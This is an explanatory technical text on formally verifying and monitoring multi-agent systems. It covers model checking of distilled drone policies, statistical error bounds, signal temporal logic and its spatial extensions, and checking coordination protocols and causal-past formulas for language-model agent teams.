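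Perhaps "task success" includes partial captures, or L4 has an extra condition that its formula omits, but the published definitions don't settle the question. The first paper by Farooq and Iqbal also leaves "success" undefined, and the 38.8% success it reports for four agents comes from a different task, with three to five targets and moving obstacles.

The ambiguity also affects the return. Full capture earns a bonus of 100 points, so the difference between 43.8% and 73.8% is worth 30 points per episode on average. A formula at least lets readers find such a contradiction, which the phrase "task success" alone would have hidden.

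### Three ways of communicating

The codebook method is called VQ-VIB. The researchers also trained two teams with older communication methods, CommNet and TarMAC. CommNet averages the drones' messages, while TarMAC lets each drone choose how much weight to give each message. In both, a message is a list of 64 continuous numbers.

| Method | Task success | Tree agrees with network | Properties satisfied | Checking time |
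|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB | 73.8% | 97.9% | 16 of 18 | 52 min |
| TarMAC | 71.8% | 86.3% | 14 of 18 | 3 h 12 min |
| CommNet | 70.2% | 84.7% | 13 of 18 | 2 h 48 min |

Task success differs by less than four points, while the number of satisfied properties differs by three. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that formulas can detect differences that an average misses, because the model checker tested the trees, and the trees for TarMAC and CommNet are much poorer copies of their networks than VQ-VIB's. TarMAC's tree chooses a different action from its network 13.7% of the time, compared with 2.1% for VQ-VIB.

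Poor copying could explain the whole difference. Even for VQ-VIB, the trees did worse than the networks on all six properties that the researchers simulated. A 2.1% disagreement between the two lowered the figure for coordinated capture (C5) by 3.7 points. If the effect grew in proportion to the disagreement, TarMAC's tree would lose about 24 points on C5, which VQ-VIB passes by only 7.4. There is no particular reason to expect exact proportionality, but a much smaller effect could still make a team fail two or three properties.

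Within VQ-VIB, the team also satisfied fewer properties when the copy was worse. With 64 codes instead of 128, agreement fell to 95.8% and the team satisfied one fewer cooperation property. The less accurate trees may explain this, but fewer codes may also make the drones coordinate less well.

The comparison shows that drones with a fixed set of messages are easier to model. PRISM needs a finite number of states, so the researchers had to sort the continuous messages into 128 groups before they could check them. It is still unknown whether the drones with fixed messages also behave better. Simulating the original TarMAC and CommNet networks and checking the same formulas on the traces could test this, but the published simulations cover only VQ-VIB.

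### Do the results apply to the networks?

The researchers derive a worst-case bound on how far the trees can mislead. If tree and network agree at every step, they produce the same run, so their collision probabilities can differ by at most the probability of a disagreement somewhere in the episode. By the union bound, this time over steps, that probability is at most Hε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. So

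p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound of 4.2 contains no information, as the researchers acknowledge. The bound should arguably be 21, because five drones make 1,000 decisions in 200 steps and a disagreement by any of them could change the run.

Even with the smaller sum, guaranteeing a collision rate below 1% this way would require ε to be at most 0.0035%, or about one disagreement in 29,000 decisions. Only 7% of the disagreements happened with another drone within a distance of 2, which partly explains why disagreements caused few collisions. But even if only those close-range disagreements could lead to a collision, the bound would still be about 30%.

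The better evidence comes from simulation. Over 10,000 episodes, the original networks came within 0.6 points of the trees on the three safety properties tested, but the differences were 4.4 points for full capture and 3.7 for coordinated capture. The networks' 48.2% for full capture still missed the threshold by more than the margin of error, which is about one point.

The researchers describe the safety differences between the trees and networks as within the 95% confidence intervals, but in their own figures the difference for separation is 0.6 points and the margin is 0.29. The networks are therefore measurably safer than the trees, though the difference is small.

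The frequencies used to model the other drones are another source of error. The researchers propose replacing each frequency with a 99% confidence interval and calculating the worst case, which they say would raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%. That estimate is probably too low. They give the intervals a width of 0.03 to 0.05, based on a median of 87 samples each, but the exact interval they name can't be narrower than 0.059 with 87 samples. At least half of the intervals must therefore be wider than stated, and the collision limit leaves little room for a higher figure.

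Some methods avoid distillation. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a tool called COOL-MC, which starts in the initial state, queries the trained policy for its action, adds the possible next states to the model and repeats this for every state it reaches. The model contains the policy's own choices, so there is no imitation error. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) extends this to teams by adding a variable that records whose turn it is. But the agents must see the full current state, and the method substitutes the most likely action wherever a policy chooses at random. The drones see only their surroundings, and their networks carry a memory from one step to the next, so neither version would work for them without changes.

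Model checking can also help interpret a failure. Given only a model of the environment, a model checker can calculate the highest probability that any policy could achieve. The 2026 paper uses this maximum as a reference. For the drones, it would show whether 43.8% is a poor result or close to the best possible. The maximum would be somewhat too high a standard, because it includes policies that know where everything is.

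Real drones move continuously, which limits any result obtained on a grid. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues proved in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that checking the safety of a system controlled by a decision tree is undecidable even for the simplest dynamics, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Dividing time into steps makes the problem solvable over a fixed period but weakens the guarantee for the continuous system. Monitors for continuous motion use signal temporal logic to check the recorded movement itself.

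### What a count of violations supports

Statistical model checking tests a formula on many simulated runs and estimates how often it holds. It needs no tree, so it tests the actual networks, but its estimate has a sampling error. This error is easiest to calculate when no run violates the formula.

If the true probability of a violation is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of n episodes without one is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this equals 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, this gives

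p ≈ 3/n.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a test of a method for evaluating AI systems recorded no errors in 20 cases. The exact upper limit was 13.9%, compared with 15% by the rule of three, which was acceptable because the researchers had set a limit of 20% in advance.

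| Episodes without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate, 95% |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

Testing the drones' 1% limit therefore takes about 300 episodes without a collision. The exact number is 299, which Kaur (2026) also gives for safety tests of language models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur distinguishes this from the question of how strongly a clean record favours one rate over another. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 299 clean episodes are only about 4.5 times as likely under the lower rate. Reaching a factor of ten takes 458 clean episodes.

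When violations do occur, the choice of confidence interval matters. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* that many tools use the textbook interval, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. This interval can miss the true value more often than its stated confidence level allows, and it has zero width when there are no violations. The bootstrap, which the drone study uses, also gives a zero-width interval in that case, because resampling episodes without a collision can never produce one.

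Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact. The networks' collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 episodes means about 20 collisions, for which this interval runs from 0.12% to 0.31%. The drone study's margin gives 0.11% to 0.29%. The trees' rate of 0.3% is just inside the exact interval and just outside the other, so the simulations don't show whether trees and networks differ in their collision rates. Both intervals are well below the 1% limit, so the networks meet it, at least from the starting positions used.

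Comparing two teams takes far more episodes than checking one against a limit. An evaluator would need about 39,000 episodes from each team to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 0.2% and 0.3% of episodes. Steps don't count as separate samples, because they depend on one another. The networks also differ from one training run to another, and a margin based only on the number of episodes doesn't account for this variation. The margins in the drone study are almost exactly those for 10,000 independent episodes of a single fixed policy, although the simulations used five random seeds.

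Sampling becomes impractical for very rare events. Showing that fewer than one episode in a million has a collision would take about three million episodes without a collision. A model checker can calculate such a probability directly, but only for the trees. The collision rate calculated from the trees differs from the simulated rate by 0.1 percentage points, a thousand times more than one in a million.

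## Distance and timing in robot teams, measured by signal temporal logic

The collision formula for the grid-world drones checked only whether two drones shared a cell, so it treated a pass in the next cell the same as one on the far side of the grid. Real robots record positions as numbers, and engineers usually want to know how close a pass was. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies the operators of LTL to numerical recordings like these.

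STL uses predicates of the form h(x) ≥ 0 instead of labels, where h is a function of the recorded state x. If d is the distance between two robots in metres, "at least half a metre apart" becomes d − 0.5 ≥ 0. G and F carry time intervals, like the bound in F≤k. G[0,3] φ requires φ to hold throughout the next three seconds, and F[0,3] φ requires it to hold at some moment in that interval.

### From a verdict to a margin

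A predicate compares a number with a threshold, so the difference between the two is a natural margin. Robustness extends this margin to whole formulas:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | the value of h at time t |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
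| F[a,b] φ | the largest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |

The recording satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. A result of exactly zero is borderline.

Suppose two robots are 3.0, 1.4, 0.6 and 1.1 metres apart at times 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the safe distance is 0.5 metres. Their mean distance is 1.525 metres. For G[0,3](d − 0.5 ≥ 0), the margins are 2.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.1. Another pair that stays 1.5 metres apart has a slightly lower mean but a robustness of 1.0. Ranking by mean distance would put the first pair ahead, even though it came within 0.1 metres of the safe distance.

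The 0.1 also means that the verdict on these four readings stands as long as each measured distance is wrong by less than 10 centimetres. If each robot's position could be wrong by 5 centimetres or more, the two errors could add up to that much, and the robots may have come too close. The formula doesn't cover what happened between readings.

Suppose the robots must also come within a metre of each other at some point to hand over a load. For F[0,3](1 − d ≥ 0), the margins are −2.0, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.1, and the robustness is the largest of these, 0.4. The two requirements together have a robustness of min(0.1, 0.4) = 0.1.

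The handover has a good margin in space but none in time, because the robots are close enough only at time 2. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) measures the margin in time separately, by how long a predicate keeps its truth value before or after a given moment. At time 2 both durations are 0, so a robot that reached for the load one reading early or late would miss it.

### What one number leaves out

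The robustness of an "always" formula depends only on the worst moment. Two robots that spend an hour 0.6 metres apart get the same robustness, 0.1, as the pair that was briefly that close. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) defines an alternative that takes averages into account. A plain average of the margins can hide a violation. If the third distance in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the robots would have breached the limit, but their average margin would still be 0.975. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the minimum and also reporting how long the robots spent below some comfortable distance.

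The choice of units can also change which requirement determines the robustness. Suppose the formula also requires at least 20% battery charge, and the charge never falls below 25%. The margins are 0.1 metres and 5 percentage points, so the robustness is the smaller number, 0.1, which comes from the distance. In centimetres, the distance margin is 10, so the robustness becomes 5, which comes from the battery. The verdict stays the same, but any ranking of runs by robustness may change.

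Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. They encountered it while searching for inputs that make a system violate its formula, where a speed in km/h and an engine speed in revolutions per minute can mask each other. The same problem affects training that uses robustness as a reward. Dividing each margin by a tolerance for that quantity makes the margins comparable, but someone has to decide how many centimetres should count as much as one per cent of charge.

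### A warning before the breach

An ordinary monitor reports a violation of "always keep your distance" only once the robots are too close. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor that predicts the rest of the run and gives a lower bound on the run's final robustness in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. It works in four steps.

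The first step is to train a trajectory predictor, which in the drone experiments is a recurrent neural network trained on 200 simulated runs. At time 50 of a new run, the monitor has the drones' positions so far, and the network predicts their positions up to time 120. The monitor then computes the robustness of the observed and predicted positions together.

The second step is to find out how far such predictions can mislead. The monitor goes through K recorded runs that the network has not seen and calculates a score for each:

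score = predicted robustness − actual robustness.

A positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic.

The third step turns these scores into a safety margin C. Let δ be the accepted chance of error. C is the score in place (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order. With 500 runs and δ = 0.2, this is the 401st. If the new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its own score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places among them. It therefore exceeds the 401st smallest at most about 20% of the time, which gives

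P(actual robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C) ≥ 1 − δ.

This method, called conformal prediction, needs no assumption about how well the network predicts. If it predicts poorly, the scores are larger, and so is the margin.

The last step allows for a deployed team that behaves differently from the recorded one. Zhao and colleagues assume the difference is at most ε. One way to measure it is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two teams in the probability of any event. If ε is 0.14, a bound that must hold in 80% of deployed runs has to hold in 94% of recorded ones. The monitor therefore takes the 471st smallest score instead of the 401st.

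If the predicted robustness were 0.9 and the margin 0.6, the lower bound would be 0.3, and the monitor would predict that the team will satisfy the formula. A negative bound means that the monitor can't rule out a violation, not that one is likely. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a controller that treats a negative worst-case robustness as a sign of imminent violation and triggers a safety override. This is cautious, so some of the overrides will be unnecessary. A monitor can gather evidence of an actual violation by applying the same four steps to ¬φ.

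The 80% also applies to all runs together, not separately to those with a positive bound. At most 20% of all runs can have a positive bound and still violate the formula, so if only half of runs get a positive bound, up to 40% of those could violate it. Like the simpler interval for an agent's share of wins, the guarantee covers only one check, at a time fixed in advance.

### A swarm that flies slightly slower

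Zhao and colleagues first test the method on a simulated F-16 that must stay at or above 60 feet for 105 time steps. After 100 steps, the monitor predicts the last five. The random noise has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. They estimate ε at 0.142 and repeat the test 50 times, with 2,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs each time. Only the version with the allowance for drift reaches the intended 80%.

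The main tests simulate a drone swarm flying past 14 obstacles in SwarmLab. The formula requires one drone in a swarm of five to stay at least 10 metres up, keep clear of the obstacles and reach the goal area by time 120. The calibration swarm has a reference speed of 6, and the test swarm has one of 5.9. In most repetitions, the lower bound again held in more than 80% of test runs once the margin allowed for drift.

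That change in speed of less than 2% gave an estimated ε of 0.172, close to the method's limit of 0.2 for an 80% guarantee. At 0.2, the bound would have to hold for 100% of the distribution that the recorded runs came from, and no finite sample can establish such a bound. For a 90% guarantee the limit is 0.1, so with this estimate the monitor could not provide that guarantee, however many runs the engineers recorded.

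The method also requires a value for ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 500 runs of the slower swarm, which was possible because both swarms were simulated. An engineer with 500 runs of the deployed swarm could calibrate on those instead and would need no allowance for drift. Without such runs, the engineer has to judge how different the real world will be, and Zhao and colleagues present ε as a setting for how cautious the monitor should be. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, handle drift differently in the related task of learning STL formulas from data. They estimate how much more or less likely each kind of run is in deployment and weight the calibration runs accordingly, so they need some deployment data but no assumed limit on drift.

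### Relays between drones

The formulas so far concern one robot or one pair, but many team requirements involve a set of relations that changes over time. In another of the SwarmLab tests, an observer on the ground can communicate directly only with drones at heights of up to 50 metres, and higher drones must relay their messages through lower ones. Drone 1's contact with the observer depends on its own height, the other drones' heights and the links between them, and the drone providing that contact may change from moment to moment.

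Plain STL has no operator for a requirement such as every robot having at least three suitable neighbours within range, so an engineer has to write out every possibility. Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators*, show how quickly the formula for this requirement grows. It needs a separate case for every set of three possible neighbours, which is 84 cases per robot in a team of 10 and 156,849 per robot in a team of 100.

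Spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL) adds operators that follow links in a network. An agent satisfies φ R[a,b] ψ (reach) if a route leads from it to an agent that satisfies ψ, the route's length is between a and b, and every agent before the last one satisfies φ. The escape operator requires a route to an agent at a certain shortest distance, with φ true of every agent along the way. "Somewhere[a,b] ψ" is short for a reach formula with no condition on the agents in between. The requirement for drone 1 is then

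G[0,120] somewhere[0,6] (height ≤ 50).

The formula requires that, at every moment up to time 120, drone 1 or a drone within a communication time of 6 of it is no higher than 50 metres. Each metre of link adds 0.2 to the communication time, so the route between the two drones can be up to 30 metres long.

The robustness of "somewhere" is the robustness at the best-placed drone within reach. If the lowest drone within reach is at 42 metres, the margin at that moment is 8 metres. Zhao and colleagues proved that the sign of the robustness still matches whether the formula is satisfied, which earlier work on STREL had stated without proof.

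However, the margin no longer protects against small position errors, because it doesn't include the length of the links. A drone at a communication time of 5.9 counts in full, while one at 6.1 doesn't count, although their positions differ by only a metre. If the low drone drifted by a metre, the 8-metre margin could disappear.

The full formula in the tests combines this requirement with the earlier ones about height, obstacles and the goal. The estimated ε was 0.140 for 5 drones, 0.077 for 7 and 0.145 for 10. With 5 drones, the version without an allowance for drift again fell short of 80%.

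An operator can't tell from a single lower bound which requirement is at risk. Zhao and colleagues therefore offer two variants that give a bound for every drone, predicate and future moment. One draws a region around each predicted position and takes the worst point in it, and the other calibrates the predicates directly. The average computing times in the table exclude trajectory prediction.

| What the monitor bounds | Calibration, 5 / 10 drones | One check, 5 / 10 drones |
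|---|---|---|
| The whole formula | 22.6 s / 47.0 s | 0.05 s / 0.09 s |
| Each predicate, from regions around positions | 0.1 s / 0.2 s | 3.1 s / 7.8 s |
| Each predicate, directly | 11.4 s / 22.9 s | 0.09 s / 0.19 s |

Engineers can calibrate before the flight, so the last column matters more in practice. Doubling the swarm roughly doubled most of the times.

The detailed variants are also much more cautious. In a comparison of three kinds of neural network with a target of 70%, the detailed variants' bounds held in all 100 test runs for every network. The bounds on the whole formula held in 78% of runs with the original recurrent network, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer. The transformer made the worst predictions, and its high figure reflects a wide margin. A bound of minus infinity would hold in every run but would be useless. The percentages also don't show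 how many real breaches the monitor announced in time or how many of its alarms were false, which an operator would want to know.

### Counting neighbours in several networks

Robots usually have more than one relation to each other. One drone may see another without being able to talk to it. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STL-GO*, extend STL with operators that count neighbours and can refer to several networks at once. (Yiqi Zhao is the first author of both studies.)

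The operator Out(g; W; E) φ looks at an agent's outgoing links in network g. It counts those that have a weight in the range W and lead to an agent that satisfies φ, and it holds if the count is in the range E. The operator In does the same for incoming links. With N drones and a network whose weights are distances in miles, safe separation for one drone is

G[0,2] Out(distance; at least 0.3; exactly N − 1) true.

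The first formula requires all N − 1 other drones to stay at least 0.3 miles from a given drone for the next two minutes. A second formula requires this for every drone. The STL-GO study checked both formulas on simulated surveillance drones, in 81 overlapping two-minute windows.

| Drones | Windows in which one chosen drone keeps its distance | Windows in which all drones do | Time to check all drones |
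|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76 | 76 | 0.005 ms |
| 10 | 74 | 64 | 0.026 ms |
| 50 | 59 | 0 | 0.6 ms |
| 100 | 64 | 0 | 2.3 ms |
| 500 | 65 | 0 | 86 ms |

With 500 drones, the chosen drone is safe in 80% of windows, but some pair of drones is too close in every window. The team verdict is always the same with 50 or more drones, so counting violations would be more useful here, as it was in STAT.

Another formula uses an operator over several networks and is meant to check that a drone can, within two minutes, both sense and communicate with another drone. However, it only requires at least one neighbour in the sensing network and at least one in the communication network, and these could be different drones. This has no effect in the simulation, because drones can only sense others that they can also communicate with. In a mixed fleet, a drone could pass by sensing one neighbour and communicating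 with another.

STL-GO can't replace STREL in every case. To express a route through the network, an STL-GO formula generally has to list every possible route, while STREL needs only its reach operator.

The original STL-GO gives only yes-or-no verdicts. Paul and colleagues added robustness and found that the usual minimum and maximum work poorly for teams. If a drone needs three neighbours, having five doesn't raise its score, although it could lose two and still meet the requirement. If nine agents have a margin of 10 and one has −0.01, the team's robustness is −0.01.

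One of their alternatives counts neighbours, so five neighbours where three are needed gives a score of 2. Another multiplies this surplus by a constant, which sets how many metres one spare neighbour counts as, and adds the result to the ordinary margin. This brings back the problem of units. In their tests with up to 100 agents, all versions identified the same runs as satisfying the formulas and took similar amounts of time. STL-GO formulas can also be used to plan a team's behaviour. *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026) uses them for search-and-rescue flights, assuming that one planner controls every drone and knows exactly how the environment will change.

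### Monitors with local information

All the monitors above receive the positions of the whole team. A robot in the field may have data only about its neighbours, as may many software agents that exchange messages. The STL-GO study therefore gives each agent its own monitor, which outputs "?" when the verdict depends on missing data. This differs from the inconclusive verdict of an LTL monitor, which depends on events that have not happened yet.

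For a count, the monitor computes the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose a robot needs at least two neighbours with enough charge and has three neighbours, of which one is charged, one is not and one is unknown. The number of charged neighbours is either 1, which would violate the requirement, or 2, which would satisfy it, so the output is "?". The monitor needs data on which links exist, even when the state of the agents at the other end is unknown. This requirement is reasonable for a fixed network but much less so for drones whose sensing links change as they fly.

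The clearest test uses real data from the 118 bike-sharing stations in Jersey City for October 2024. Each station is an agent, and the monitors check 24 hours at a time. The first formula concerns a busy station, Grove St PATH:

G[0,24](bikes < 5 → Out(travel time; at most 8 minutes; at least 5) bikes ≥ 8).

In words, whenever the station has fewer than five bikes, there are at least five ways to reach, within eight minutes, a station with eight or more bikes. The formula counts links, and the network has separate links for walking and public transport, so five ways may lead to only three stations, a smaller reserve than it appears.

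A monitor with all the data found that the formula held on all 31 days. A local monitor, with data only from nearby stations, confirmed this for 30 days and output "?" for the other.

The second formula is meant to detect bikes piling up in one area. It requires that whenever more than 15 bikes arrive at Grove St PATH in an hour, at most four stations within two miles have a net gain of more than five bikes. The formula held on 12 days and failed on 19. The local monitor confirmed the 12 days without a violation but output "?" for the other 19, so it reported none of the violations.

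The 12 good days may be those on which no more than 15 bikes arrived in any hour. The station's own records would be enough to show that, and the formula would then hold vacuously. The monitor's failure on the other days is harder to explain, since it supposedly had data from every station within 2.5 miles. The study also mentions a limit of seven minutes' travel time. If a station had to meet both conditions, the data would have been missing many of the stations that the formula counts.

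## Language-model agents whose coordination protocol is checked before and during the run

Language-model agents that write a survey paper together share files, tools and messages, and many of their failures come from the order in which they use them. The agents' prompts usually specify the intended order, but a mistake there can stay hidden until an unusual sequence of events exposes it. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write this order as a small program, so that a model checker can look for such sequences before any agent starts work.

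### Writing a protocol and checking it

A coordination protocol sets out which resources each agent may use, which messages it may send to which other agents, and in what order. Claude Opus 4.6 writes the protocol in two parts from a plain-language description of the task. The topology lists the agents, the shared resources, and the message channels with the labels each may carry. The behaviour is one short program per agent in PlusCal, a language close to pseudocode, with steps such as "wait for this message" or "take that lock". Where an agent must decide something, such as whether to approve a draft, the program allows both outcomes.

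A translator turns the PlusCal code into TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. The model checker TLC then explores every state the team can reach, for every order of steps and every decision. The drone study had to check imitations of its neural networks, whereas TLC checks the protocol itself. However, the agents may not follow the protocol during the run.

TLC checks four main properties, which can be written as formulas:

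- G ¬(hold(i,r) ∧ hold(k,r)), for different agents i and k and every lock r: two agents never hold the same lock.
- G ¬deadlock, where deadlock means that some agent has not finished and no agent can take a step.
- G(all_finished → no_lock_held): no agent finishes and leaves a lock behind for good.
- G(all_finished → channels_empty): no message remains unread at the end.

All four are safety properties. Xia and colleagues deliberately left out liveness because a reviewer may have good reason to keep rejecting a draft. Requiring every run to end would therefore rule out correct protocols. As a result, the four properties allow starvation, and a protocol in which every agent stops immediately would also pass.

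If a property fails, TLC returns a counterexample, which is a run from the start to the violation. The language model receives this run along with the protocol and edits the PlusCal code, and TLC checks the new version. Of 48 tasks, 30 passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 needed one to four repairs. Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repair attempts. All nine tasks that had locks but no messages passed on the first attempt, including one with seven dining philosophers.

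### A counterexample in 97 steps

One of the hardest tasks is to produce a survey paper with four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor-in-chief, who share six locks and 17 channels. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. Its essential events are these:

1. Each researcher sends data to the analyst and gets figures back. The analyst expects one request per researcher, so it finishes after the fourth.
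2. The reviewer asks researcher D to revise a section.
3. D begins the revision by sending new data to the analyst, which will never read the message.
4. D waits for the figures, the reviewer waits for D's new draft, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval.

These agents wait in a chain that ends at an agent that has already finished, rather than in a circle like the philosophers, so a monitor that checks only for circular waits would miss the deadlock. The protocol would have caused no trouble if the reviewer had accepted every first draft.

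The repair replaced the analyst's count with a flag for each researcher, so the analyst keeps accepting requests until all four have reported being done. A second repair fixed a similar early exit in the reviewer's program. TLC then explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

That result holds only within the bounds of the model, which by default allow at most three unread messages per channel. Xia and colleagues repeated the check on the five hard tasks with the most channels, using bounds of three, five and seven messages and a five-minute limit. Four tasks passed every time. The fifth timed out at all three bounds, although the main results list it as verified in under a minute. The verified version presumably had a lower bound or simpler retry rules, since Xia and colleagues used both remedies when TLC timed out. They acknowledge that such simplifications can remove behaviour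 the task needs.

### Four ways of running the team

For the actual runs, Xia and colleagues copied each agent's program word for word into its prompt. They compared four arrangements, all with simulated tools:

- In the monitored version, agents use tools to send messages and take locks, and a monitor rejects any operation that the topology does not allow.
- In the prompt-only version, agents have the same prompts and tools, but nothing checks their operations against the topology.
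- In the mediator version, a separate program carries out all lock and message operations for the agents.
- In free chat, agents coordinate in a shared chat room without locks, channels or a protocol.

Each arrangement had 432 runs with GPT-5-mini, covering 48 tasks, three levels of injected tool faults and three repetitions. Average completion is the share of objectives that the team met, and full completion is the share of runs in which it met all of them.

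| Arrangement | Average completion | Full completion | Tool calls that hit a held resource | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 89.4% | 81.5% | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| Prompt only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 7.3% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Free chat | 75.0% | 29.3% | 61.2% | 32.6% |

Average and full completion rank the four arrangements in the same order, but the gap between best and worst is 14 points on average completion and 52 on full completion. The gap in the average is smaller because unfinished runs receive partial credit. The monitored team failed much less often than the free-chat team, but it achieved less when it did fail. If the average is taken over runs, the two columns imply that an unfinished monitored run met about 43% of its objectives, compared with about 65% for an unfinished free-chat run.

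Ranking by the rate of deadlock or livelock gives a different order. The mediator has the lowest rate, but its teams left more than half of their runs unfinished, and at most one in twelve of the unfinished runs had deadlocked or livelocked. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Like the philosophers who never ate, its teams did well on a safety property but badly on progress.

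Prompts alone nearly stopped agents from breaking locks. There were 8 lock violations in the 432 prompt-only runs, compared with 879 in free chat. Prompts were much less effective against deadlock and livelock, which ended about one run in five. This may be because an agent can respect a lock by itself, whereas avoiding deadlock may require several agents to follow the agreed order.

When the weaker GPT-5-nano replaced GPT-5-mini, average completion fell by about 15 points with the monitor or mediator and by 30 to 36 points without either. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol for the smaller drop. But the prompt-only agents had instructions from the same protocol, so the comparison is better evidence of the benefit of enforcing a protocol than of verifying it.

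The monitored and mediator versions had no lock violations, which was guaranteed because their locks make a second agent wait. A formula about which agent holds which lock would therefore test only the environment, as with STAT's nearest-agent rule. The number of rejected operations is more informative about the agents. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations with GPT-5-mini (about three per run) and 2,350 with GPT-5-nano (about five per run).

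The monitor checks each operation without keeping a record of earlier ones. In effect it checks G allowed, where "allowed" means the topology permits the current operation. An agent that takes two permitted locks in the wrong order therefore passes, and Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to departures from the protocol of this kind. They suggest recording each agent's place in its program, which would turn the monitor into an automaton like the one for bounded waiting.

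To isolate the effect of the repairs, Xia and colleagues also ran, for 15 tasks, both a protocol that had failed TLC's check and its repaired version, with the same monitor and 270 runs in total. Repair lowered the rate of deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1% and raised average completion from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest when tools failed.

One of these tasks shows how easily ordinary testing can miss a fault. In the unrepaired protocol, a developer locks the code repository and then the build server, while another agent locks them in the opposite order. TLC found the resulting circular wait. The team never deadlocked in nine actual runs, and the three runs without tool faults met every objective, but nine runs without a deadlock are compatible with a deadlock rate of up to 28%.

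### When there is no single order of events

The formulas so far assume that someone can put all events into one sequence. A central program can do this, but agents on different machines learn about each other's actions only through messages, which take time to arrive.

Suppose a tester T checks a patch and a committer C decides whether to merge it into the main code. T's tests pass, and T tells C. Another test then fails, and T sends a second message. C merges the patch after receiving the first message but before the second arrives.

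One event happened before another if the same agent performed it earlier, if the first was sending a message and the second was receiving it, or if a chain of such links connects the two. Events with no such connection are concurrent. The failed test and the merge are concurrent because no message about the failure reached C before the merge.

Vector clocks let the agents work this out. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent in the team and adds 1 to its own counter at each of its events. Every message carries the sender's counters. The receiver keeps the larger of the two values for each agent, then adds 1 to its own counter for the receipt.

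| Event | Counters for (T, C) |
|---|---|
| T: tests pass | (1, 0) |
| T: sends "passed" | (2, 0) |
| T: a further test fails | (3, 0) |
| T: sends "failed" | (4, 0) |
| C: receives "passed" | (2, 1) |
| C: merges | (2, 2) |

One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is larger than the other's and at least one is smaller. The first test result, at (1, 0), therefore happened before the merge at (2, 2). The failure at (3, 0) has a larger first counter than the merge but a smaller second counter, so neither happened before the other.

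A log may list the test failure before C's merge or after it, and both orders are consistent with everything the agents could observe. The formula "whenever C merges, no test has failed so far" is false in the first case and true in the second, so the verdict depends on how someone assembled the log.

### Formulas about the causal past

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, avoids this problem by limiting each formula to events that happened before the point of decision, along with the current event. The formula @T(φ) means that φ holds at the latest event of T about which the deciding agent could have information. Two further operators look backwards along one agent's own events. Y φ means that φ held at the previous event, and φ S ψ ("since") means that ψ held at some point and φ has held ever since. C's condition for merging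 is then, in simplified form,

@T(status ≠ failed S status = passed).

C's counters at the merge are (2, 2), so the latest event of T that counts is the second one, when the status was still "passed". The condition holds, so C may merge. Bollig's full version also requires a clean security scan and checks that both results are for the patch proposed for merging. The status resets to "pending" at the start of each new patch so that an old pass doesn't count.

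The merged patch is still faulty. The formula tests whether C decided properly given the information it had, while a formula over all events tests whether the team merged a bad patch. An evaluator may well want both, since slow messages can still cause problems for a team whose members all decide properly.

Like other formulas about the past, these never need an inconclusive verdict, but missing information counts as false. If no message from T has reached C, even indirectly, @T(φ) is false for every φ. A committer that has heard nothing from the tester therefore satisfies ¬@T(status = failed), a condition one might use to require "no known failure". Bollig avoids this problem by requiring a pass.

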